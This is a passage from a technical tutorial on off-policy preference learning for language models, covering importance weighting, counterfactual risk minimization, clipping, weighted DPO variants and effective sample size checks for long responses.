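Suppose a thumbs-down counts as a loss of 1 and a thumbs-up as 0. In the earlier log of 900 A's and 100 B's, users gave a thumbs-up to half the A's and 80% of the B's. A policy that always gives A has an estimated loss of 0.5, and one that always gives B has 0.2. Now suppose the old policy could also give an answer C, but so rarely that C doesn't appear in the log. A policy that always gives C has an importance weight of zero on every record, so its estimated loss is zero, and training would choose it without any evidence that users like C.

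Swaminathan and Joachims prevent this by scaling the losses to lie between −1 and 0, so a thumbs-up becomes −1 and a thumbs-down 0. The estimates are then −0.5 for A, −0.8 for B and 0 for C, and training chooses B. For other ratings, subtracting the largest possible loss and dividing by the range gives −1 for five stars, −0.5 for three stars and 0 for one star. The scaling amounts to assuming that users would give the worst rating to any response missing from the log.

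*Clipping* replaces each importance weight $w$ with $\min\{M, w\}$, where $M$ is a cap, so that a few responses with tiny propensities can't dominate the estimate. It also limits how far training moves the policy. Suppose the logging policy gave A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. If a new policy gives B with probability $q$, its weight on each B is $10q$. With $M = 3$, raising $q$ above 0.3 doesn't increase B's contribution to the estimate but does reduce A's, so the best-scoring policy gives B only 30% of the time. The paper's rule of thumb is to set $M$ near the largest propensity divided by the smallest. Here that ratio is 9, and the best-scoring policy gives B 90% of the time. For long responses, whose propensities differ by many orders of magnitude, the rule gives a cap too high to be useful.

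In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) instead clip the propensity, raising any value below a floor to that floor. A floor of 0.2 would halve every weight on B, which would reduce its estimated approval from 80% to 40% and train the model to choose A every time.

Even clipped estimates are much noisier for some policies than for others. A policy close to the logging policy has weights near 1, while a policy that favors rare responses depends on a handful of records. Swaminathan and Joachims prove that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, every policy in the class satisfies

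$$R(\pi) \le \hat{R}^M(\pi) + \sqrt{\frac{18\, V(\pi)\, Q}{n}} + \frac{15\, M Q}{n - 1}.$$

Here $R$ is the true average loss, $\hat{R}^M$ is the clipped estimate, and $V$ is the variance of the clipped, weighted losses in the log. The quantity $Q$ grows with the flexibility of the policy class and as $\gamma$ shrinks. For a large language model it would be so big that the bound guarantees nothing, but the bound still suggests what to minimize:

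$$\hat{R}^M(\pi) + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{V(\pi)}{n}}.$$

This is the CRM objective. The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

With $\lambda = 2$ and no clipping, always giving B still scores highest on the log of 1,000 records. Its score is an approval rate of 0.80 minus two standard errors, or 0.63. On a log of 100 records with the same proportions, the standard error for that policy is 0.27 and its score falls to 0.26. The highest-scoring policy on this smaller log gives B only 19% of the time, not much more than the logging policy's 10%.

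One recommendation is to choose $M$ and $\lambda$ using held-out records. If $M$ is so small that it clips every weight, all policies get the same estimate. If $\lambda$ is too large, a policy that assigns no probability to the logged responses again scores best, because its estimate has no variance.

London and Sandler replace the variance penalty with a penalty on the distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. In their experiments this worked about as well, and it was simpler and took less computation. The KL penalty in RLHF could have a similar effect for a language model if the reference policy is close to the logging policy.

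### Propensity overfitting

Scaling the losses to between −1 and 0 causes the opposite problem. Raising the probability of a logged response can then only lower the estimated loss, even if users disliked similar responses. A flexible model can therefore achieve a low estimated loss by memorizing the log, which is known as *propensity overfitting*.

Suppose a log has 1,000 different prompts, each with ten equally likely answers, and users approve of each answer half the time. A policy that always gives the logged answer has a weight of 10 on every record, so IPS estimates its approval rate as $10 \times 0.5 = 5$, or 500%. The true rate is 50%. The variance penalty hardly helps, since the estimate's standard error is only 0.16.

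*Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (London, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the remedy used in an earlier method, BanditNet, which trains on the self-normalized estimate. Here, dividing 5 by the mean weight of 10 gives the correct 50%. A policy can no longer score higher by raising the probability of every logged response at once.

A policy can still raise its self-normalized approval rate to 100% by memorizing only the approved answers, although its true rate remains 50%. This is ordinary overfitting to chance, so a team still needs held-out prompts to detect it.

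Self-normalization is awkward in training because the denominator depends on the whole log, while training normally processes a small batch at a time. BanditNet instead subtracts a constant $b$ from every reward, which London and colleagues report is equivalent to self-normalization for a suitable $b$. With $b = 0.5$, a thumbs-up counts as 0.5 and a thumbs-down as −0.5, and repeating every logged answer earns nothing. The suitable $b$ is the best policy's self-normalized score, which nobody knows in advance, so a trainer has to try several values. If $b$ is too high, avoiding the logged answers becomes the best strategy again. London and colleagues found negative rewards of this kind "critically important" in their experiments.

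### A CRM objective for votes

The pairwise form of IPS from Xu and colleagues gives each record half the winner's importance weight. Substituting it into CRM gives an objective to maximize:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{2} \min\{M, w_\theta(y_w)\}.$$

Here $w_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Both responses must come from the same logging policy $\pi_{\text{log}}$. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so moving probability away from the logged responses does not increase the objective.

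The losing response doesn't appear in $u_i$ at all, which leaves the objective open to propensity overfitting. We can fix this with the version of the doubly robust estimator that predicts 50% for every vote:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\big[w_\theta(y_w) - w_\theta(y_l)\big].$$

Raising both weights by the same amount now has no effect. (With this version, avoiding the log scores one half, the same as keeping the old policy, so a penalty for moving away from that policy is still useful.)

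A weighted DPO loss looks similar but has a different purpose:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big).$$

The weight $W_i$ sets how much a vote counts when the model learns to predict votes. CRM estimates how often the new policy would win and adjusts the policy to raise that estimate.

In the earlier example with two answers, the logging policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and voters prefer B to A in 70% of comparisons. A policy that gives B with probability $q$ has a win rate of $0.46 + 0.2q$, so CRM without a penalty always chooses B and wins 66% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 1$ and the logging policy as its reference gives B only 37% of the time, because it stops once it correctly predicts the 70% preference for B. Reweighting doesn't change this result, because every comparison of A with B has the same weight.

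### Which distribution to weight toward

To make logged pairs imitate pairs from a target policy, the weight must correct for how often the logging policy produced each response:

$$W = \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

CRM needs only one of these ratios at a time because it leaves the opponent's response as the logging policy produced it. The product of the ratios varies much more than a single ratio. If the target policy in the two-answer example gives B 80% of the time, the single weights are 0.25 and 4. Because these weights are uneven, 1,000 records carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones, or 95 if the records are weighted by products instead.

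A trainer also has to choose the target policy. The natural choice is the policy that training will produce, but it doesn't exist yet. The trainer can instead use the current model and update the importance weights as it changes. The code must then treat these weights as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise, because the DPO loss is never negative, training could reduce the weighted loss to zero by making every logged response improbable, the same failure that Swaminathan and Joachims prevent by scaling. The trainer can also train in stages and weight toward the policy from the previous stage.

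Published methods differ most in the denominator of the weight. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) omits it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference policy's probability. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the logging policy's probability to weight the training of a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues use the logging policy's probability to estimate a win rate, as CRM does.

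| Method | Weights | What must be true of the logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| WPO (Zhou and colleagues) | Product of the current model's probabilities | It produces all responses equally often |
| IS-DPO (Nguyen and colleagues) | Product of ratios to the reference policy | It is the reference policy |
| Corrected reward modeling (Ackermann and colleagues) | Product of ratios to the logging policy | Its probabilities are known |
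| Doubly robust optimization (Xu and colleagues) | One ratio for each response | Its probabilities are known, or the preference model is right |

### WPO

Zhou and colleagues weight each logged pair by $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the product of the current model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. They imagine sampling pairs from the current model and keeping only those already in the log, with their votes. The kept pairs would appear in proportion to this product.

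This leaves the log's imbalance in place. In the earlier example with three responses, 98% of the mixed pairs compared response 1 with response 3. Training starts from a uniform policy, which gives all pairs the same WPO weight, so those comparisons still make up 98% of the loss. Long responses rarely repeat exactly, but if the log has a thousand versions of one answer and a single version of another, the first kind of answer still has more influence on the loss. Ackermann and colleagues show that the weights are a correct adjustment only when the logging policy is uniform.

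In practice, Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, because the raw product would be tiny. The earlier 300-token response gets a weight of 0.9 instead of $2 \times 10^{-14}$. They then adjust for how confident the model is at each token, because otherwise the model's own samples would count more for some prompts than for others. These steps keep the weights moderate, but the correction is no longer exact, even for a uniform logging policy.

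They trained two models on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. They also tried a hybrid dataset that included the trained model's own answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an automated judge. Each is an average over five random seeds, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Model and data | DPO | WPO |
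|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, other models' answers | 20.6% (0.7) | 24.4% (1.4) |
| Llama 3 8B, other models' answers | 28.2% (0.5) | 33.8% (1.3) |
| Mistral 7B, hybrid | 37.9% (1.2) | 42.0% (1.7) |
| Llama 3 8B, hybrid | 44.2% (1.2) | 45.8% (1.3) |

If WPO helps by making old data resemble the model's own output, it should help less with hybrid data, which was true for Llama but not for Mistral. Another experiment casts more doubt on this explanation. A correction for sampling would need weights for both responses, but weighting pairs only by the losing response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the winning response was usually worse than plain DPO. WPO may work mainly because it puts less weight on lowering the probability of responses that the model would rarely write.

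The gains didn't carry over to other tests. Llama's average on six standard benchmarks was 71.6 with DPO and 70.2 with WPO when both used other models' answers. With hybrid data, its score on grade-school mathematics was 75.1 with DPO and 66.7 with WPO. Ackermann and colleagues ran both methods as baselines, and WPO was ahead in only three of six combinations of model and task, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO.

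### IS-DPO and its clipping formula

Nguyen and colleagues want to prevent *over-optimization*, in which a model gets worse as training moves it away from the reference policy. They trace part of the problem to a squared term in an approximation of the DPO loss. This term acts like a KL penalty when the responses come from the current model. With old responses, it mostly restrains the model on answers the reference policy tended to give, and probability can shift to answers nobody has rated.

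The paper's example of a choice among four actions illustrates this. As $\beta$ falls and the policy moves further from the reference, the gradient of the squared term becomes less aligned with the KL gradient and can even point the opposite way. With importance weights, the two gradients stay closely aligned. In the paper's experiments with language models, the weighted loss also reduced over-optimization, especially when $\beta$ was small.

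Their weights are convenient because DPO training code already computes both probabilities, so the log doesn't need to include them. But this works only if the reference policy generated the log under the same decoding settings. The trained model normally starts as a copy of the reference, so every weight is 1 at the first step, whatever policy produced the data. The imbalance in the three-response example would again remain. Computing the weights for a log from an older model requires the recorded sampling probabilities.

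Anyone implementing the method should also check the clipping. According to the text, the authors limit the weights to a maximum value $\epsilon$. Their printed formula, however, takes the larger of $\epsilon$ and the weight, which sets a minimum and leaves the enormous weights untouched. The formula for a cap is

$$W = \min\left\{ \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},\ \epsilon \right\}.$$

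### Corrected reward modeling and its ablation

In standard RLHF, the reward model is trained on votes on the starting model's responses, but then scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model between stages of reinforcement learning. They reuse the same votes each time, weighting the response pairs to better match what the current policy would produce, so they need no new responses or labels. They justify this by assuming that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly.

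Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight $W_{\max}$ and, for a typical model class, shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. A maximum weight of 10 would therefore require about 100 times as many votes as a maximum weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

The first test of the method used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, soon stalled, while three rounds of training with unmodified importance weights produced a policy close to the best possible.

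In the language model experiments, a starting model wrote 278,496 pairs at a temperature of 1, so its raw probabilities were also its sampling probabilities. A large reward model replaced human voters and also judged the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, Pythia 1B beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time after PPO and 73.6% of the time after three stages of the new method, averaged over three seeds. DPO reached 43.7%. The new method also beat standard reinforcement learning in the five other combinations of model and task (PPO in four, GRPO in one), with one seed each. The new method took about 19% longer to run.

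Besides changing the weights, the method resets parts of the training software between stages and moves the KL anchor. Standard PPO penalizes distance from the starting model, but here each stage penalizes distance from the policy that the previous stage produced. These changes were tested separately on one seed.

| Run | Win rate | Gain over PPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% | 0.4 |
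| PPO with the new KL anchor | 67.5% | 7.9 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | 9.0 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | 12.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the new anchor, which does not require propensities. If the run with the new anchor moved it only once, the fair comparison is with two stages, and the corrected reward model adds 1.1 points. If the run moved the anchor twice, the corrected reward model adds 4.2 points. Each version was run only once, and neither gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method. In another table in the paper, a two-stage run with the same weight settings reached 74.4%, which is 5.8 points above the two-stage result here.

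Even if the gain of 4.2 points is real, it could come from retraining the reward model rather than from the weights, because none of these runs retrains it without weights. The weights probably had little effect on training, since they were compressed so strongly that a ratio of a million became about 1.002 and a ratio of one in a million about 0.986. Testing this would require retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1, moving the anchor on the same schedule, and repeating both the weighted and unweighted versions over several seeds.

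The paper shows that the whole procedure beats PPO. Weakening PPO's KL penalty helped, but not enough to match the procedure, which also won when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the votes and judged the results. However, the language model experiments are weak evidence for recording sampling probabilities.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu and colleagues turn their win-rate estimator into a training objective:

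$$\max_\theta\ \hat{p}_{\text{DR}}(\pi_\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \hat{\pi}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This method is close to counterfactual risk minimization (CRM) applied to votes, with a KL penalty in place of the variance penalty. Its direct-method part needs new responses from the model at each training step, but DPO does not. The method also clips the importance weights.

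As in evaluation, the error bound for this method contains only the product of the errors in the propensities and the preference model. PPO's bound contains the full error of its reward model, and DPO's contains the full error of its reference policy. The constants in the three bounds may differ, so the method may not do better on a given log.

On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method beat seven variants of DPO. Its win rates ranged from 57.5% against ORPO, which uses no reference policy, to 98.5% against IPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about level with DPO. A version with a more flexible preference model did best.

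The comparison with PPO is the most useful for judging the weights, because both methods used the same reward model. But PPO aims for a high average reward and the other method for a high win rate, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. The experiments also didn't use recorded sampling probabilities. For the summaries, the probabilities came from a publicly available model that the authors describe as misspecified, and for the Anthropic data, they came from a substitute model the authors trained. The experiments therefore didn't test the method's strongest guarantee, which applies to a log with correct sampling probabilities.

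### Logs with one rating per response

A team can use CRM on thumbs-up clicks and star ratings without forming pairs. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, apply the same IPS formula to texts with numerical ratings and call the method *causal preference optimization*. They also develop a doubly robust version that adds a model of the ratings.

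The paper treats the problem as causal because readers often choose what they read. For instance, people who use hate speech are more likely to seek it out and to rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings could learn that hateful text is good. Randomly assigning texts to readers prevents this self-selection. A chatbot that samples one response at random assigns texts in this way, although users still choose the prompts.

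One of their datasets contains comments from Reddit and Gab, with labels for hate speech. Another contains short texts about the Hong Kong protests, assembled from randomly chosen passages. Readers of these texts rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. The propensities are known in principle, since an experimenter who assigns $n$ texts uniformly gives each text a $1/n$ probability of being assigned.

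However, those probabilities don't suit a language model. The model can write countless texts that the experiment never included, so the support condition fails, and it gives the included texts almost no probability. Lin and colleagues instead took the propensities from a copy of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned on the texts. They explain that estimated probabilities can account for chance differences between the sample and the design. Using the copy also puts the propensities on a similar scale to the language model's probabilities, but the weights then depend on how well the copy fits, and the guarantee for known propensities no longer applies. A chatbot log with recorded sampling probabilities wouldn't need these estimates.

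GPT-4 judged the trained models' completions of 2,000 prompts per dataset. On the hate speech data, the doubly robust version did significantly better than both plain fine-tuning and training on the rating model alone. On the Hong Kong data, plain IPS beat both baselines and the doubly robust version. The ratings there were hard to predict, and the paper suggests that the rating model may have added noise.

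They then trained the Hong Kong rating model on ratings with the sign reversed, so that it learned to prefer the worst texts. Results from training on the rating model alone got significantly worse, but those from the doubly robust version didn't, because its IPS part still used the true ratings. The judging was noisy, though. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.22, and the annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.17.

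London and colleagues compared training directly on the IPS estimate with training to predict rewards, using ensembles of decision trees rather than language models. Training on the IPS estimate gave the better policy on three of four public datasets.

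## Checking the weights on long responses

Correct propensities can still be useless if the responses are long. A response's importance weight is a product with one factor per token, so small differences between two policies compound. Suppose each token is a choice between two words. The logging policy gives both a probability of 0.5, and the target policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. After 1,000 tokens, half of the responses have a weight below 0.007, although the average weight is still 1 because a few weights are enormous. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *VESPO* that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length and makes plain importance weighting impractical.

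### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* of a weighted log is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ if all weights are the same and falls to 1 if a single record has all the weight. In the earlier two-answer example, the mean weight is 1 and the mean square is 3.25, so 1,000 records counted as only 308. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that the variance of a weighted average is roughly the variance of a single record divided by $n_{\text{eff}}$, as long as the weights and outcomes are only weakly correlated.

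The effect of length follows from this formula. In a large log the mean weight is 1, so the effective share $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ is $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. The log-weight of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If there are $T$ tokens ($T$ is no longer the temperature) and each log-ratio independently has standard deviation $s$, the sum is roughly normal with variance $v = Ts^2$. Let $\mu$ be its mean. For a variable whose logarithm is normal,

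$$\mathbb{E}[w] = e^{\mu + v/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{2\mu + 2v}.$$

The first has to equal 1, so $\mu = -v/2$ and the second becomes $e^{v}$. Therefore

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-Ts^2}.$$

The table uses $s = 0.1$, which matches the choice between two words. The pair column is for losses that multiply the weights of both responses, such as a reweighted DPO loss, which doubles the exponent.

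| Tokens per response | Effective share, one response | Effective share, both responses | Half the total weight comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 14% | 1 response in 6 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 1 in 79 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | about 1 in 1,300 |

The decay doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Fakoor and colleagues note that the mean square of a token ratio is 1 plus the chi-square divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In the two-word example it is 1.01, so the exact share is $1.01^{-T}$, which gives the same percentages. In real text, $s$ differs between tokens and between prompts, so measuring the variance of whole log-weights is better than multiplying a typical token's variance by the length.

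Generating text with one engine and scoring it with another reduces the effective sample size, even if the model is unchanged. Ma and colleagues' measurements for Qwen3-8B imply a divergence of 0.32 over 500 tokens. If the log-weights are normal, their variance is twice the divergence, so the effective sample size would be about 53% of the actual sample size. With 8-bit numbers in one engine and BF16 in the other, Zhang's figures imply about 0.02%.

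The calculated $n_{\text{eff}}$ is often too high for long responses. It can't fall below 1, but for 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens the formula gives 0.45. If a log contains none of the rare responses with huge weights, its weights look more even than they should. The variance $v$ of the log-weights is much easier to estimate, so $n e^{-v}$ is a useful second figure.

### What each remedy leaves of the correction

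Most remedies replace $w$ with a function $\phi(w)$ that varies less. Shen and colleagues show that this corrects exactly toward a different policy, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{log}}(y)\,\phi(w(y))$, so we can check how close that policy is to the target. At 500 tokens with $s = 0.1$, the average log-weight is −2.5 for responses from the logging policy and 2.5 for responses from the target policy. The last column of the table shows how much of this gap the reshaped weights close.

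| Weights | Effective share | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.7% | 100% |
| Clipped at 50 | 5% | 88% |
| Raised to the power 0.77 | 5% | 77% |
| Raised to the power 0.5 | 29% | 50% |
| Raised to the power 1/500 | over 99.99% | 0.2% |
| Raised to the power 0.001 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

**Clipping**, which CRM also uses, covers more of the distance than raising the weights to a power that gives the same effective share. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, clipping shifts the self-normalized estimate by at most 1 minus the mean clipped weight. Here the mean is 0.84, so the bias is at most 0.16.

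**Flattening** raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Ackermann and colleagues use 0.001 for their corrected reward model, which turns a ratio of $e^{50}$ into about 1.05 and so removes almost all of the correction. Their main experiments also limit the ratio to 10 before applying the power. They describe the power as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens, but a geometric mean would use a power of 1/106, about nine times larger.

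They also tried four powers without the limit, with one run each. The win rates were 74.3% for 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03. A power of 0.03 turns a ratio of $e^{50}$ into a substantial weight of 4.5, but there was no sign in these runs that a stronger correction helped.

Length normalization raises a response's weight to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is its length in tokens, so the correction gets weaker as responses get longer. If the average token log-ratio is 0.01, a response of 100 tokens has a true weight of 2.7 and one of 1,000 tokens has a true weight of about 22,000. After normalization, both have a weight of 1.01. When Shen and colleagues added this normalization to their method, training collapsed around step 350, but it stayed stable without it. They think normalization let long responses dominate the updates, which made the model write even longer ones.

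**Token-level ratios** weight each token's contribution to the gradient by that token's ratio alone. With $s = 0.1$, the effective share across tokens is 99% at any length, because the ratios are not multiplied along the response. However, a token's weight does not account for how likely the target policy was to reach that point. In the earlier example with hidden reasoning, the reasoning about tenancy law would get a weight of 2 and the letter after it a weight of 1, although the new model would produce the whole sequence twice as often. Shen and colleagues show that token-level weighting is a first-order approximation that leaves out such effects between tokens. It is reasonable for short responses and ratios close to 1. A token-level effective sample size of 99% therefore does not show that weights for whole responses are usable.

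Staying close to the logging policy adds no bias, but it restricts which policies a team can evaluate or train. The divergence over a whole response is $v/2$, so an effective share of 20% allows a divergence of 0.8 at any length. This means $s = 0.057$ at 500 tokens and $s = 0.040$ at 1,000 tokens.

### Controlling the weights during training

Much of the 2026 work on this problem is in reinforcement learning, where a slightly older copy of the model generates the training responses. The experiments below mostly use mathematics problems scored automatically, so they provide little evidence about noisy human votes.

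Shen and colleagues derive a smooth function for reshaping the weight of a whole response. It keeps the implied policy close to both the old and the new one and limits the variance. For responses with above-average rewards, they use

$$\phi(w) = w^2 e^{3(1-w)},$$

and for the others $w^3 e^{2(1-w)}$. The first function gives a weight of 1 when $w = 1$, 0.20 when $w = 2$ and about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ when $w = 10$. Ordinary importance weighting would count that last response ten times. This method practically discards it, and learns mainly from responses that both policies produce about equally often. That can stabilize training, but it can't repair a log in which the new model's favorite answers are rare.

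Each batch of responses was split into as many as 64 successive updates to test the method on older data. The table shows Qwen3-30B-A3B's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 4 updates per batch | 64 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| VESPO (reshaped response weights) | 70.0% | 61.8% |
| GSPO (length-normalized weights) | 59.9% | 47.6% |
| GRPO (clipped token ratios) | 54.0% | 48.6% |

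On the smaller Qwen3-8B, with 8 updates per batch, VESPO only tied with the best alternative. For each method, Shen and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are probably too high.

Huang and colleagues use the effective sample size to set the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta \sqrt{\frac{\text{effective share of this batch}}{\text{effective share with fresh data}}}.$$

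The square root comes from a common rule for choosing learning rates, which treats a batch with a low effective sample size as a small batch. If the share falls from 80% to 20%, the learning rate halves. In a run with responses ten updates old and weights clipped at 8, the effective sample size collapsed first, then the divergence between the policies jumped and accuracy dropped. The full method also changes the reward baseline to reduce variance. On a task with tool use, it matched the accuracy of training on fresh data in about 42 hours instead of 105. Lowering the learning rate reduces the harm from an unreliable update but doesn't add information to a fixed log.

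Fakoor and colleagues instead use the token-level effective share as the cap on each token's weight. They also penalize moving away from the logging policy, more heavily as the share falls. In one experiment they sampled at temperatures other than 1, but their engine recorded the raw log-probabilities, so the effective sample size couldn't reflect the change. With one run per configuration, their method stayed stable at a temperature of 1.2 while GRPO collapsed, and both collapsed at 0.6.

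### Objectives without importance weights

Other methods avoid multiplying by a ratio at all. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) starts from the same formula as DPO, with the logging policy as the reference, and fits the log-ratio by regression:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)} - \hat{A}\right)^2\right].$$

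The advantage $\hat{A}$ is the reward minus a baseline calculated from several responses to the same prompt. The method, OAPL, still needs the logging policy's probabilities, which it takes from the inference engine, but a log-ratio of 50 enters the loss as 50 instead of $e^{50}$.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, attribute the success of such objectives to caution about high rewards. They show that the best policy changes the probability of a response by a factor $\rho$ that satisfies

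$$\log \rho + \tau \rho = \hat{A}/\beta,$$

where $\tau$ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\tau = 0$, this is the usual RLHF solution, and an advantage of $5\beta$ multiplies the probability by $e^5 \approx 148$. If $\tau = 1$, the same advantage multiplies it by only 3.7. The policy still favors good responses, but a few lucky samples can't take it over.

The baseline determines $\tau$. Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL's theoretical baseline makes $\tau$ zero or negative, which exaggerates high rewards even more than the usual solution does. In practice, OAPL calculates the advantage with a larger $\beta$, which makes $\tau$ positive. Sakhi and colleagues propose using the reward minus the group's average plus $\beta$, which guarantees that $\tau$ is at least 1. In their tests with Qwen3-8B and responses up to 256 updates old, this version was more stable than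 OAPL with the theoretical baseline. The tests don't show whether it beats OAPL with the larger $\beta$ used in practice.

The logging policy still influences the result when the ratio is dropped. Sakhi and colleagues also consider maximizing reward-weighted log-likelihood. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{log}}(y)$ times its average reward. In the first example, the logging policy gave A 90% of the time and B 10%, with approval rates of 50% and 80%. This objective raises B's probability to only 15%. If we applied the regression to votes, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a response's average reward would be its win rate against the logging policy. The result would then depend on the sampling proportions, as it does with IPO.

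Logarithms also have a practical advantage. The gradient of the IPS estimate contains the importance weight, so it nearly vanishes for any response to which the current model assigns a very low probability, and training may never recover such a response even if it is good. The gradient of a log-likelihood doesn't contain this weight. In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) argues that when there are many possible actions, difficult optimization becomes a bigger problem than inaccurate estimates. Weighted log-likelihood objectives beat more sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

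### Networks that fit every record

In the classifier experiments mentioned earlier, importance weights lost their effect once the network had separated the classes. A calculation suggests the same could happen with DPO. Let $u$ be the argument of $\sigma$ in the loss for one vote, and $W$ the weight of that vote. If training can change each $u$ separately, gradient descent raises it at a rate of $W\sigma(-u)$, which is about $We^{-u}$ once $u$ is large. After training for a time $t$, $u$ is therefore about $\log(Wt)$. A weight of 100 adds only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to $u$, however long training continues. When an unweighted vote has reached $u = 10$, a vote with weight 100 has reached about 14.6, and the model predicts both with more than 99.99% confidence.

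Weights can still matter if training stops before the model fits every vote, or if the model can't fit them all, for example because voters disagree about the same pair or the model is misspecified.

IPS has a different problem, propensity overfitting, in which a flexible model scores well by memorizing the logged answers. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) argue that such failures occur even with known propensities because the learned policy depends on which answer the logging policy happened to sample. A model that predicts approval avoids this because the same predictions can be right whichever answer appears. In their experiments with large neural networks, predicting rewards and choosing the best action worked better than training on IPS.

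They also show that doubly robust training reduces to reward prediction if the reward model fits its training data exactly. Similarly, if the win-rate estimator's preference model has memorized the votes, the difference between vote and prediction is zero on every record, and so is the correction. Training the preference model on one part of the log and calculating the correction on another solves this.

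### Choosing between weighting, clipping and new votes

1. Run the mean-weight check first, because the effective sample size can't detect wrong propensities. In the two-answer example, using raw probabilities by mistake raises it from 308 to 424.
2. Group the responses by number of tokens and calculate $n_{\text{eff}}$ for each group. For a DPO loss that weights both responses, use the product of the weights and the combined length. Subtracting the group's largest log-weight before exponentiating prevents overflow and doesn't change the result.
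3. Calculate $n e^{-v}$ as well, where $v$ is the variance of the log-weights in the group, and use the lower figure.
4. Set a threshold based on the decision at hand. The standard error of a self-normalized win rate is roughly $0.5/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so 400 effective records give 0.025, just enough to tell 0.55 from 0.50.
5. Use unclipped weights for groups above the threshold. For the others, find the highest cap that brings $n_{\text{eff}}$ up to the threshold, and calculate the largest possible bias, 1 minus the mean clipped weight. If that bias could change the decision, collect new votes.

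The table applies this to 20,000 responses of each length, with $s = 0.1$ and a threshold of 400.

| Tokens | Effective records, unclipped | Cap | Effective records, clipped | Largest possible bias | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,360 | none | | | Weight |
| 200 | 2,710 | none | | | Weight |
| 500 | 135 | 300 | 440 | 0.04 | Clip |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 430 | 0.51 | Collect new votes |

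For the longest responses, 400 new votes comparing the two policies directly would give a standard error of 0.025 without any weights.

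## Using logs whose sampling probabilities are zero or unknown

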